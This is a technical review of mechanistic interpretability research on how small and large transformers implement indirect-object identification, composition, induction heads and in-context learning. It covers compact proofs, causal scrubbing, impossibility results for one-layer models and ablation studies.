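*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) tested what one layer can learn on a simplified language task. In a sentence such as "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to", the next word should be the name that has appeared only once. Adhikari removed everything except the names and two marker tokens, so the model had to predict "John" after "John Mary Mary" and "Mary" after "John Mary John". The task used six names, which gave only 60 possible sequences, and the model's residual stream had eight dimensions.

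A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. A model with two heads in the same layer reached 100% accuracy. One head attended about equally to the two names at the start and raised both. The other put about half its attention on the repeated name, and its output mostly raised the correct name relative to the incorrect one. When the model added the two outputs, their contributions to the incorrect name largely cancelled.

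Adhikari describes the result as similar in spirit to Shlegeris's argument, because skip-grams supposedly can't solve this task. But the result supports that argument less than it appears to, because the model also had information about position. Suppose a name gains one point for appearing in first or second place and loses one for appearing in third. After "John Mary Mary", John has one point, while Mary and the four absent names have zero. This rule only adds separate contributions, so skip-trigrams that depend on position can implement it. However, even these skip-trigrams can't handle Shlegeris's four strings.

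The rule may also explain why one head wasn't enough. A head has a single OV circuit, so it can't raise a name's score in one position and lower it in another. When Adhikari trained the two-head model without position information, its accuracy fell to about 70%.

The eigenvalue test scores heads from −1 to 1, where 1 means that all eigenvalues are positive. The head that raised both names scored 1, and the contrasting head scored 0.55. That score makes the contrasting head look like a copying head on balance, although much of its effect is to favour one name over another.

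Adhikari also trained a model with one head in each of two layers, where the later head can use the output of the earlier one. Even in a model this small, the explanation for how this happens wasn't obvious. The 2025 abstract says it happens through queries and values, but the abstract of the version published in 2026 says it is mainly through queries and keys.

### Understanding as a shorter proof

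Disputes like these are hard to settle without an agreed measure of understanding. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes one. If researchers understand how a model works, they should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, a stronger guarantee, or both.

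They tried this on attention-only transformers with one layer and one head. Each model read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check them all for comparison. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

Path expansion showed that the QK circuit assigns higher scores to larger numbers, almost regardless of the current token. Each increase of one multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4. The OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to, and the direct path contributes very little. The head therefore attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. These models solve the task through the competition for attention that Shlegeris emphasized.

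The team then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each is a program that reads a model's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. Where an explanation leaves something out, the program must use the worst case, so a poor explanation leads to a weak guarantee. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

| Proof strategy | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (mean of 151 models) |
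|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Split the model into paths and check simplified inputs | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

Splitting the model into paths saved the most work. Gross and colleagues showed that a model gets an input right if it gets a set of simpler inputs right. These simpler inputs keep the original's largest number and last number, and contain at most one other number. Checking only these reduced the work by a factor of about four million and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. This strategy relies almost entirely on the decomposition Elhage and colleagues introduced, so its success is strong evidence that the decomposition captures real structure in the model.

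Still shorter proofs treat all sufficiently small numbers alike, because the largest number should draw attention away from every one of them. This reduced the work by another factor of 16 but caused a larger drop in the guarantee, to about 70%. Some even cruder strategies guaranteed practically nothing. The guarantee tended to be stronger when the explanation of attention matched a model's weights more closely, even for proofs of the same length.

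Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. The model represents 64 numbers with vectors of length 32, and they didn't know how the weights copy so many numbers through so few dimensions. To check that the head copies correctly, they had to multiply out the OV circuit and inspect the result. Elhage and colleagues had established copying in much the same way. This method can confirm that a head copies without revealing how its weights make this possible.

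Small errors caused another problem. The QK circuit is a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation of the whole product is very accurate. But a proof that approximates each matrix separately must allow for all the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspected that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice. If they are right, a model could be well understood in every ordinary sense and still have no short proof. They suggested that future work might settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

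*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. The method has also exposed weak explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to small networks without attention that had learned to combine permutations (reorderings of a set of objects). Earlier researchers had published two conflicting accounts of how these networks work, and Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful guarantee from either. Their own explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained.

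In both projects, people had to work out the explanation and write the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes this as the main obstacle to using the method on larger models, and proposes deriving proofs from crosscoders instead. A crosscoder describes the activations in several layers of a model as combinations of a shared set of learned features. In principle, a single procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof. In tests on small language models that write children's stories, the procedure gave meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about a complete model.

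## What does a second layer add?

In a one-layer model, every head works directly on the token embeddings. In a two-layer model, the second-layer heads also receive whatever the first-layer heads have added to the residual stream, so one head can use the output of another. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. The online post *Formalizing composition* points out that without it, a transformer with several layers would be equivalent to a single layer with the same total number of heads.

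### Three kinds of composition

An earlier head's output can affect a later head's queries, keys or values. Q-composition affects the query at the position the later head attends from, and K-composition affects the keys at the positions it might attend to, so both change where the head attends. V-composition affects the values, which changes only the information the head moves from the positions it attends to.

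V-composition is the easiest to write down. Suppose head $h_1$ in the first layer moves information from position $k$ to position $j$, and head $h_2$ in the second layer moves it on to position $i$. Adding up all the possible stops along the way gives

$$\sum_{k} \Big( \sum_{j} A^{h_2}_{ij} A^{h_1}_{jk} \Big)\, W_O^{h_2} W_V^{h_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1}\, x_k .$$

When a second-layer head moves information that a first-layer head has already moved, their combined effect has the same form as the output of one ordinary head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its output and value weights are the product of theirs. Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. A model with 12 heads in each of two layers has 24 ordinary heads but 144 virtual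 ones. In deeper models, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, which is one reason the team suspected that virtual heads might matter more in large models.

Q- and K-composition have no similar shortcut. A second-layer head computes attention scores by multiplying two inputs, each the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the 12 first-layer heads. Multiplying these two 13-term sums gives 169 terms per head. One term compares the two tokens directly, as in a one-layer model. Of the rest, 12 involve only Q-composition, 12 involve only K-composition, and 144 involve both.

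A trained model may use only a few of these terms. Each head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream, so heads can easily operate without affecting one another. Finding out which heads do combine requires experiments.

### An induction head, step by step

Elhage and colleagues found that their small two-layer models used composition mainly to build induction heads. One of their test passages was the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, in which the name "Dursley" appears several times. The model's vocabulary splits the name into the tokens " D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose the input is a special start token followed by "Dursley and Mrs Durs", and the model must predict the next token.

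| Position | Token | Previous token | Does it match the current token, "urs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | none | no |
| 1 | D | (start) | no |
| 2 | urs | D | no |
| 3 | ley | urs | yes |
| 4 | and | ley | no |
| 5 | Mrs | and | no |
| 6 | D | Mrs | no |
| 7 | urs | D | no |

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a transformed copy of that token's embedding to the stream. The stream at position 3 then contains the token "ley" and the information that "urs" came just before it.

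In the second layer, the induction head at position 7 computes its query from the current token, "urs". Its keys depend mainly on what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 3, one place after the earlier "urs", represents "urs" rather than "ley". The query matches this key, and the head attends to position 3. Its values come from the tokens themselves, so it copies "ley" and raises the logit for "ley" as the next token.

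The matching depends on a single K-composition term in the head's QK circuit. If $h_1$ is the previous-token head and $h_2$ the induction head, this term adds approximately

$$t_i^{\top} M\, t_{j-1}, \qquad M = W_E^{\top}\, W_Q^{h_2\top} W_K^{h_2}\; W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1}\, W_E ,$$

to the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The matrix $M$ is another table of token pairs. If its diagonal entries are larger than the rest, the score is high whenever the token at position $i$ is the same as the token just before position $j$.

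An induction head, unlike the copying heads of one-layer models, responds to what followed the current token earlier in the same text. It can therefore make much more confident predictions, even about names that never appeared in training. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the start token and adds almost nothing.

Models that keep position information in the residual stream can reach the same result by Q-composition. *Induction heads illustrated*, an online walkthrough, describes the method as pointer arithmetic. A first-layer head finds the earlier "urs" and copies its position, 2, to position 7. The second-layer head then adds one and attends to position 3. The walkthrough notes that such heads seem to form less easily. They are also impossible in models like Anthropic's, unless the model somehow recomputes positions. The walkthrough reports no known evidence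 that models do this.

### The first tests

The model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed in detail seemed to contain very little composition. To measure K-composition between two heads, they calculated

$$\frac{\lVert W_Q^{h_2\top} W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_Q^{h_2\top} W_K^{h_2} \rVert_F \; \lVert W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

and subtracted the value they would expect from random matrices. The Frobenius norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Similar formulas gave Q- and V-composition. In their diagram of the results, one first-layer head had strong K-composition with several second-layer heads, and nothing else stood out. That first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token. The second-layer heads often attended to earlier copies of the token that was about to come next.

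A pattern on one well-known paragraph is weak evidence, so the team also tested the heads on tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, with the sequence repeated three times. Ordinary word associations are useless on such text, but the second-layer heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. This is strong evidence about what the heads do, because the input was so unlike anything in training.

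It is weaker evidence about how they do it, so the team also examined the weights. If the proposed mechanism is right, the OV circuit should copy tokens and the matrix $M$ should match each token with itself, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored close to the maximum on both measures. The researchers considered whether this was circular, since they had chosen these heads for their strong K-composition. They argued that it was not, because strong composition does not make the eigenvalues positive. Multiplying a matrix by −1 reverses the sign of every eigenvalue but leaves the norm unchanged.

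They also checked whether they had been right to ignore virtual attention heads. Each one seemed unimportant, but 144 of them might still matter together. A virtual head exists only in the expanded equations, so the researchers could not simply switch it off. Instead they ran the model several times on the same text:

1. They ran the model normally and recorded every attention pattern.
2. They ran it again with those patterns fixed, saved the output of each head, and put zeros in its place. Only the direct path reached the logits.
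3. They repeated this, but replaced each head's output with the one saved in step 2. This added the paths that pass through a single head.
4. They repeated it once more with the outputs saved in step 3, which added the paths through two heads.

The drop in the model's loss (its prediction error) from one run to the next shows how much each group of paths contributes. Virtual heads contributed little. Among the paths through a single head, those through second-layer heads contributed most. Because the attention patterns were held fixed, the experiment measured only the importance of V-composition, not the importance of Q- or K-composition.

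### The bug

After publication, the team found an error in a library it had written to speed up calculations with large matrices. The library sometimes moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other. This is harmless for eigenvalues and for the sum of the diagonal entries, but it can change the Frobenius norm. A small invented example shows the difference:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

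Both products have only zero eigenvalues, but the norm of $AB$ is 0 and the norm of $BA$ is 1.

For K-composition, the team meant to calculate the norm of $W_Q^{\top} W_K W_O W_V$, where the first two matrices come from the later head and the last two from the earlier one. The library instead moved $W_Q^{\top}$ to the end, or $W_V$ to the front. The result measured how much the later head built its query from the part of the residual stream into which the earlier head had moved its information. An induction head does this with its previous-token head, so the faulty measure responded strongly to induction and filtered out most other composition.

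The bug affected only one diagram, but the claim that the model had almost no other composition was based on that diagram. In the corrected version, the link with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, an online study of a two-layer attention-only model, describes a similar arrangement. An induction head combines with a head that stores a kind of average over the previous four or five tokens, and together they can continue repeated sequences of two to five tokens.

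In a comment under Shlegeris's post, *One layer transformers aren't equivalent to a set of skip-trigrams*, Olah acknowledged that the team had misunderstood the induction heads in its two-layer model. He said the team chose the model because, as far as they understood at the time, it was "the simplest case study of attention head composition we could find", not because its induction heads were representative. The 2021 paper supports this. It describes the one-token shift as the "minimal way to create an induction head" and mentions other two-layer models with heads that match more than one token. But readers could easily mistake the simplest case for the usual one, and the model looked so simple partly because of the bug.

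Even the correct formula may not be the best way to find heads that work together. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces*, compared it with a measure based on the angles between the sets of directions that two heads' weights cover. The angle-based measure more clearly picked out the known interactions between heads in the circuit for telling which of two named people is receiving something.

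### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the standard account of induction heads more strictly, using a method called causal scrubbing. The method treats an explanation as a claim about which activations don't matter. If the explanation is right, replacing those activations with ones from an unrelated text should not change how well the model predicts.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes how Redwood tried this on its own two-layer attention-only model, which had eight heads per layer. The researchers found two induction heads and a previous-token head by inspecting attention patterns. They selected passages ending in tokens after which induction is especially useful. The model's loss on these passages was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text from the rest of the model. An explanation's score is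 the percentage of this 0.053 difference that is still recovered after scrubbing everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation.

The standard account consists of three claims: the queries come only from the embedding of the current token, the keys come only from the previous-token head, and the values come only from the embedding of the token that the head attends to. Tested separately, these claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the difference, but tested together they recovered only 35%.

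Redwood then refined the account step by step:

| What the account allows the induction heads to use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the actual attention patterns of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
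| The same, but with simpler descriptions of those four heads | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The four heads are the previous-token head and three others that often attend to every copy of the current token. These copies all have the same embedding, so attending to them has much the same effect as attending to the current token alone, which is how Redwood's simpler description treats the three heads. This explains much of the poor result for queries. The induction heads had learned to use a version of the current token that first-layer heads had altered, rather than its bare embedding. This counts as Q-composition in Elhage and colleagues' terms, although it brings in little information from elsewhere in the text.

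The previous-token head also had exceptions. In "I've", it skipped the apostrophe and attended from "ve" to "I". Redwood's simpler description of this head uses a short list of quotation marks and common words to sort positions into typical and atypical. The researchers admitted that the description was somewhat wrong, but it raised the overall score from 86% to 89%.

These percentages don't measure how much of the model anyone understands. They can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and they apply only to passages that Redwood selected because induction helps there. Scores on all tokens were lower. The percentages do show that the standard account leaves out much of what determines where these heads attend. Redwood asked some of Anthropic's researchers to guess the result for the standard account, and their guesses were roughly right, so specialists already knew that the account was a simplification.

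In the discussion under Shlegeris's post, a critic cited the results as evidence that induction heads also do unrelated things. Olah objected to this use of the results. He compared it to a researcher who thinks a neuron detects golden retrievers, then learns that it detects floppy ears on several breeds of dog. The neuron still does one thing, although the researcher described it wrongly. The critic agreed that the scrubbing results probably didn't bear on whether induction heads do other things. That question remained open, though Redwood thought that the two heads it studied probably did.

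### Why one layer is not enough

A first-layer head computes each key from the token at that position and, in some models, the position itself. The key for "ley" is the same whether the token before it was "urs" or "Brad", so the head cannot use the fact that "ley" followed "urs" to attend to it. The head can attend to the earlier "urs", but the value there contains no information about the next token. A one-layer model can learn during training that "ley" often follows "urs", but it has no obvious way to infer this from its context.

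This argument covers only a single head, but the example with four strings showed that several heads in one layer can do unexpected things together. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a limit for any number of heads. The induction heads task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token.

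The proof imagines two people. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she can send him only one message, it must be at least $k$ bits long, because each of the $2^k$ possible lists needs a message of its own. Now the two of them write a text together:

$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \ldots e_k\, f_k\; ?$$

Alice's bits are $f_1$ to $f_k$. Bob puts a question mark in front of the bit he wants and a zero in front of each of the others. At the final question mark, the correct output is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

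In a one-layer transformer, the keys and values for Alice's tokens don't depend on anything Bob wrote, so she can calculate her tokens' share of each head's output by herself. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of her values and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds the share of his own tokens and works out the model's answer. If the model has $h$ heads, vectors of length $m$ and numbers with $p$ bits of precision, the length of her message is proportional to $hmp$. The message must contain at least $k$ bits, so $hmp$ has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

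The argument fails for two layers, because by the second layer the stream at each of Alice's tokens can contain information about the token Bob placed before it. If the vocabulary has no more tokens than the text, a two-layer model can do the task with a constant number of heads, a constant vector length, and a precision that grows only as the logarithm of the text's length. A one-layer model must therefore be exponentially larger.

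The proof holds for any function applied to the attention layer's output at each position, so it also covers a one-layer transformer with an MLP of any size. The limit comes from the lack of a second round of attention, not from leaving out MLPs.

However, the theorem describes how size must grow and does not rule out any particular model. With 12 heads, vectors of length 768 and an assumed 16 bits per number, $hmp$ is about 147,000 for the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, far more than the roughly 1,000 bits Alice must send for a text of 2,048 tokens. Weights that solve the task might therefore exist for a model of that size, but the available evidence suggests that they are hard to find by training. Sanford and colleagues report that Bietti and colleagues (2023) found one-layer transformers hard to train on a version of the task, while two-layer transformers could learn it.

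The same kind of proof applies to other tasks. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, small one-layer models also cannot check whether brackets in a long string are correctly nested.

### What two layers can represent and learn

*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that a transformer with two single-head attention layers and no MLP layers can implement the basic induction head. In this construction, as in the 2021 account, the first layer uses only the relative positions of tokens, and the second uses only the similarity between them.

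It is harder to determine how many layers a model needs when patterns are longer. To study longer patterns, researchers train transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the next token's probabilities depend only on the last $k$ tokens. The model has to estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself. For $k = 1$, an ordinary induction head can do this by finding earlier copies of the current token. For $k = 3$, the model has to find earlier places where the last three tokens occurred in the same order.

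One earlier analysis suggested that the number of heads a shallow transformer needs to match the last $k$ tokens grows in proportion to $k$. Another showed that three layers with one head each are enough for any $k$. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two-layer transformers can represent induction heads for every $k$, which fits Redwood's finding that its induction heads used the last three tokens. But proofs of this type show only that suitable weights exist.

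*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examines how training finds such weights. On an artificial task that rewards induction, the loss stayed high at first, then fell suddenly to almost zero as the induction circuits formed. Accuracy reached 99.99%. Removing the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output, while leaving the second layer's inputs unchanged, lowered accuracy only to 99.98%, so by this stage those heads mattered almost entirely for what they supplied to the second layer. Earlier in training, they had also helped with predictions directly, perhaps through skip-trigrams.

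## Did induction heads turn up in large models and do the same job?

In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues published evidence that induction heads also form in larger models. They proposed that these heads might produce most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. The two claims need separate evidence, because induction heads could exist in every large model and still contribute little to in-context learning. The evidence that they exist in large models is now very strong. The claim about in-context learning has held up less well, and how well depends on what researchers measure.

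### A definition by behaviour

The 2021 paper confirmed its induction heads by examining weights, which is much harder in a model with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

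This definition let researchers look for induction heads in any transformer, but it doesn't specify how the heads work. The team saw evidence that GPT-2 uses the pointer-arithmetic method for some of its induction heads, but they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. When researchers say that a large model has induction heads, they usually mean only that some of its heads behave as the definition describes.

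The paper covered 34 models:

- small attention-only models with one to six layers;
- small models of the same depths with MLP layers;
- "full-scale" models, from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters;
- models with a modified form of attention, together with unmodified ones for comparison.

All the models except the ordinary one-layer ones formed induction heads. Training some of the small models only on books did not change this. In full-scale models with more than 16 layers, the team also found a few heads that attended like induction heads but lowered the logit of the token they attended to. The team's definition of induction heads excludes these.

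Other researchers have since found the same behaviour in models from other developers. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) tested all 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B on random tokens. About 3% of them had a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, meaning they gave, on average, at least 30% of their attention to the tokens an induction head should attend to. The highest score was 0.98. This kind of measurement has become routine. For example, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) applied a similar one to base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

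Results for newer architectures are more preliminary. DeepSeek's large models use multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by compressing the information behind every head's keys and values into one short vector per token. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a model of this type with 114 million parameters and classified its 192 heads. They found five induction heads, all in layer 12, and suggested that the shared vector had forced them into the same layer. The five heads had induction scores of only 0.19 to 0.25, while the best previous-token head scored 0.97 on its own measure. These scores were measured on short children's stories, so they aren't comparable with scores on repeated random tokens. One small model is not enough to show that the architecture caused the clustering.

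Induction also appears in models without attention heads. Mamba, a state-space model, reads text one token at a time and updates an internal state instead of looking back at earlier positions. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), Mamba's internal states were very similar at matching points in a repeated sequence, a sign that it detected the repetition. It needed longer contexts than transformers do before induction appeared.

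### What the 2022 score measured

To find out how much induction heads contributed, Olsson and colleagues needed a measure of in-context learning. They compared the model's loss at the 50th token of a text with its loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. With the sign chosen so that a higher score is better, this is

$$S = L_{50} - L_{500} = \text{mean}(\ln p_{500}) - \text{mean}(\ln p_{50}),$$

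where $p_n$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token at position $n$. The unit is the nat, which is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The choice of positions was somewhat arbitrary, but the team found that other choices led to the same conclusions.

Early in training the score was below 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose abruptly to about 0.4, where it stayed. Since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$, a score of 0.4 means the model typically assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, for example 30% instead of 20%. A score of 0.15 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.16.

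Induction heads formed in the same window of training, which the team called a phase change. The induction bump in the loss curve also appeared then, and it was the only place where the curve was not convex. None of this happened in the one-layer model.

The predictions that changed were the ones an induction head would affect. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

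The timing is suggestive, but something else could have caused both changes. The team pointed out that the phase change might be when a model first learns to combine layers. Induction heads would then be one of several results, and other kinds of composition might account for part of the improvement. The timing is also less precise for the full-scale models, because the team had at most 15 snapshots of each, compared with 200 of each small model.

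The score also stayed at about 0.4 across very different model sizes, from a two-layer model to the 13-billion-parameter model. Olsson and colleagues listed this among their unexplained curiosities. They found that large models predict better at every position, but gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens and afterwards improve by about the same amount as small ones. Brown and colleagues had found that larger models were much better at learning tasks from examples, so a score that barely differs between the largest and smallest models can't measure that ability very well.

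### Smeared keys and ablations

The team also tried to move the phase change by altering the architecture. In the "smeared key" models, each head received information about the preceding token directly, without an earlier layer to supply it. Its key at position $j$ became a mixture of two ordinary keys:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}.$$

Each head learns $\alpha$ in training, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. In a text containing "Dursley", the key at "ley" can now include information about "urs", so a head in the first layer can find "ley" when "urs" appears again.

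If induction heads were responsible for the sudden improvement, a one-layer model with smeared keys should improve too, and it did. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change earlier than usual. This is better evidence than a coincidence in time, because the researchers changed one thing and the in-context learning score responded as they had predicted. The improvement is also less likely to depend on learning to combine layers, since a model with only one layer showed it. But the experiment covered only models with one or two layers. The team concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in the score, and that larger models might use other mechanisms too.

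Ablation provided the most direct evidence. The team removed individual heads from the small models more than 50,000 times and measured the change in the in-context learning score. In the small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change until the end of training.

Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers. In an attention-only model, in-context learning is essentially a sum of contributions from heads. In a model with MLP layers, it can also come from those layers processing information that heads have moved, so the effect of removing a head is no longer simply that head's contribution. Oddly, in the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one of the induction heads changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others.

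The team had no ablations for the full-scale models. It graded its own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

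The evidence was strongest for models without MLP layers and weaker for large models, which are the ones that matter for the 2021 bet. The conclusion about large models depended partly on extrapolation. The team argued that if the mechanism changed with size, its measurements should have shown some sign of the change. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the main measurement was a score that hardly varied with size.

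### Heads that translate

In-context learning includes much more than repeating a phrase, so induction heads would have to do something more general to explain most of it. Olsson and colleagues proposed that the heads match and copy similar tokens as well as identical ones, and gave examples from their 13-billion-parameter model.

One head in layer 7 helped with translation. Given a sentence in English followed by versions in French and German, it attended from each word to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next. Its attention followed the differences in word order between the languages. On random tokens, it had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 and a copying score of 0.20, so it also met the definition of an induction head. It did not always raise the logit of the correct translation directly, perhaps because later layers had to process its output first.

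Another head matched lines of the same type in an invented classification task. Each line contained a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a number from 0 to 3 that labelled which of the four combinations it was. At the colon before the number, the head attended to earlier lines of the same type. After "January bird", for example, it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but is of a different type. On similar texts, it placed about 65% of its attention on lines of the right type. This head also scored well on the tests with random tokens.

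These examples show that a head can repeat random tokens and also take part in more abstract matching. They don't show how often this happens or how much of the model's in-context learning depends on it. The team rated them only as evidence of plausibility. They suggested that the same circuit might do both jobs if earlier layers give similar representations to words such as "temple" in English and French, but they could not check this from the weights because the model had MLP layers.

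### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova ran the missing kind of experiment on two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They measured few-shot accuracy, or how often a model answers correctly after seeing a few examples of a task. In one task, the model had to label a string of letters "Foo" if it had a pattern such as X H X H, and "Bar" if it was random. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

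They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, replacing each head's output with its average output on unrelated text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. In another test, they left the heads in place and blocked only their attention in the induction pattern.

| Change to the model (letter-repetition task, ten examples) | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
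|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| 1% of heads removed at random | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 1% of induction heads removed | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Induction pattern blocked in the top 1% | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| 3% of heads removed at random | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Top 3% of induction heads removed | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Induction pattern blocked in the top 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% |

Removing the selected one per cent of Llama's heads, about ten, eliminated most of what the model had gained from the examples. Blocking the induction pattern did nearly as much damage, and in InternLM2 it usually did more. This suggests that the selected heads mattered at least partly because of the induction pattern.

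Removing induction heads also hurt looser matching. In a task much like the one with months and animals, the model had to distinguish fruit–animal pairs from furniture–profession pairs, and the examples never included a close copy of the question. Removing 1% of the heads lowered Llama's accuracy only from 99.4% to 96.2%, but removing 3% lowered it to 69.4%. Removing a random 3% of heads left it at 98.3%.

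Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy on standard language tasks compared with no examples. For judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing Llama's top 1% of induction heads reduced this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. For judging the sentiment of film reviews, the reduction was 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. For hate-speech detection in Llama, however, removing induction heads reduced the benefit no more than removing random heads did.

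These results support a large role for induction heads in few-shot learning. But Crosbie and Shutova acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out other important mechanisms. They also chose heads by a single score, and a head with a high score may do other things too.

### Function-vector heads

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads whose outputs represent a whole task, such as naming the capital of a country. Averaging these outputs over many prompts for the same task gives a function vector. When researchers add this vector to the model's activations, the model tends to perform the task even without useful examples. In GPT-J, an earlier open model, some of the heads responsible were induction heads. Others attended to the answers in the examples, as an induction head might, but did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

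Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for that task. The head's function-vector score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer:

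$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y].$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the correct answer $y$.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors. In the rest, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated, since the top heads in one ranking were typically at about the 90th to 95th percentile of the other. Removing induction heads could therefore also remove some function-vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt argued that earlier studies had overlooked this.

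They first removed heads as Crosbie and Shutova had done. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads reduced it further. They then repeated the experiment, this time keeping any head that also ranked in the top 2% for the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model both types mattered about equally.

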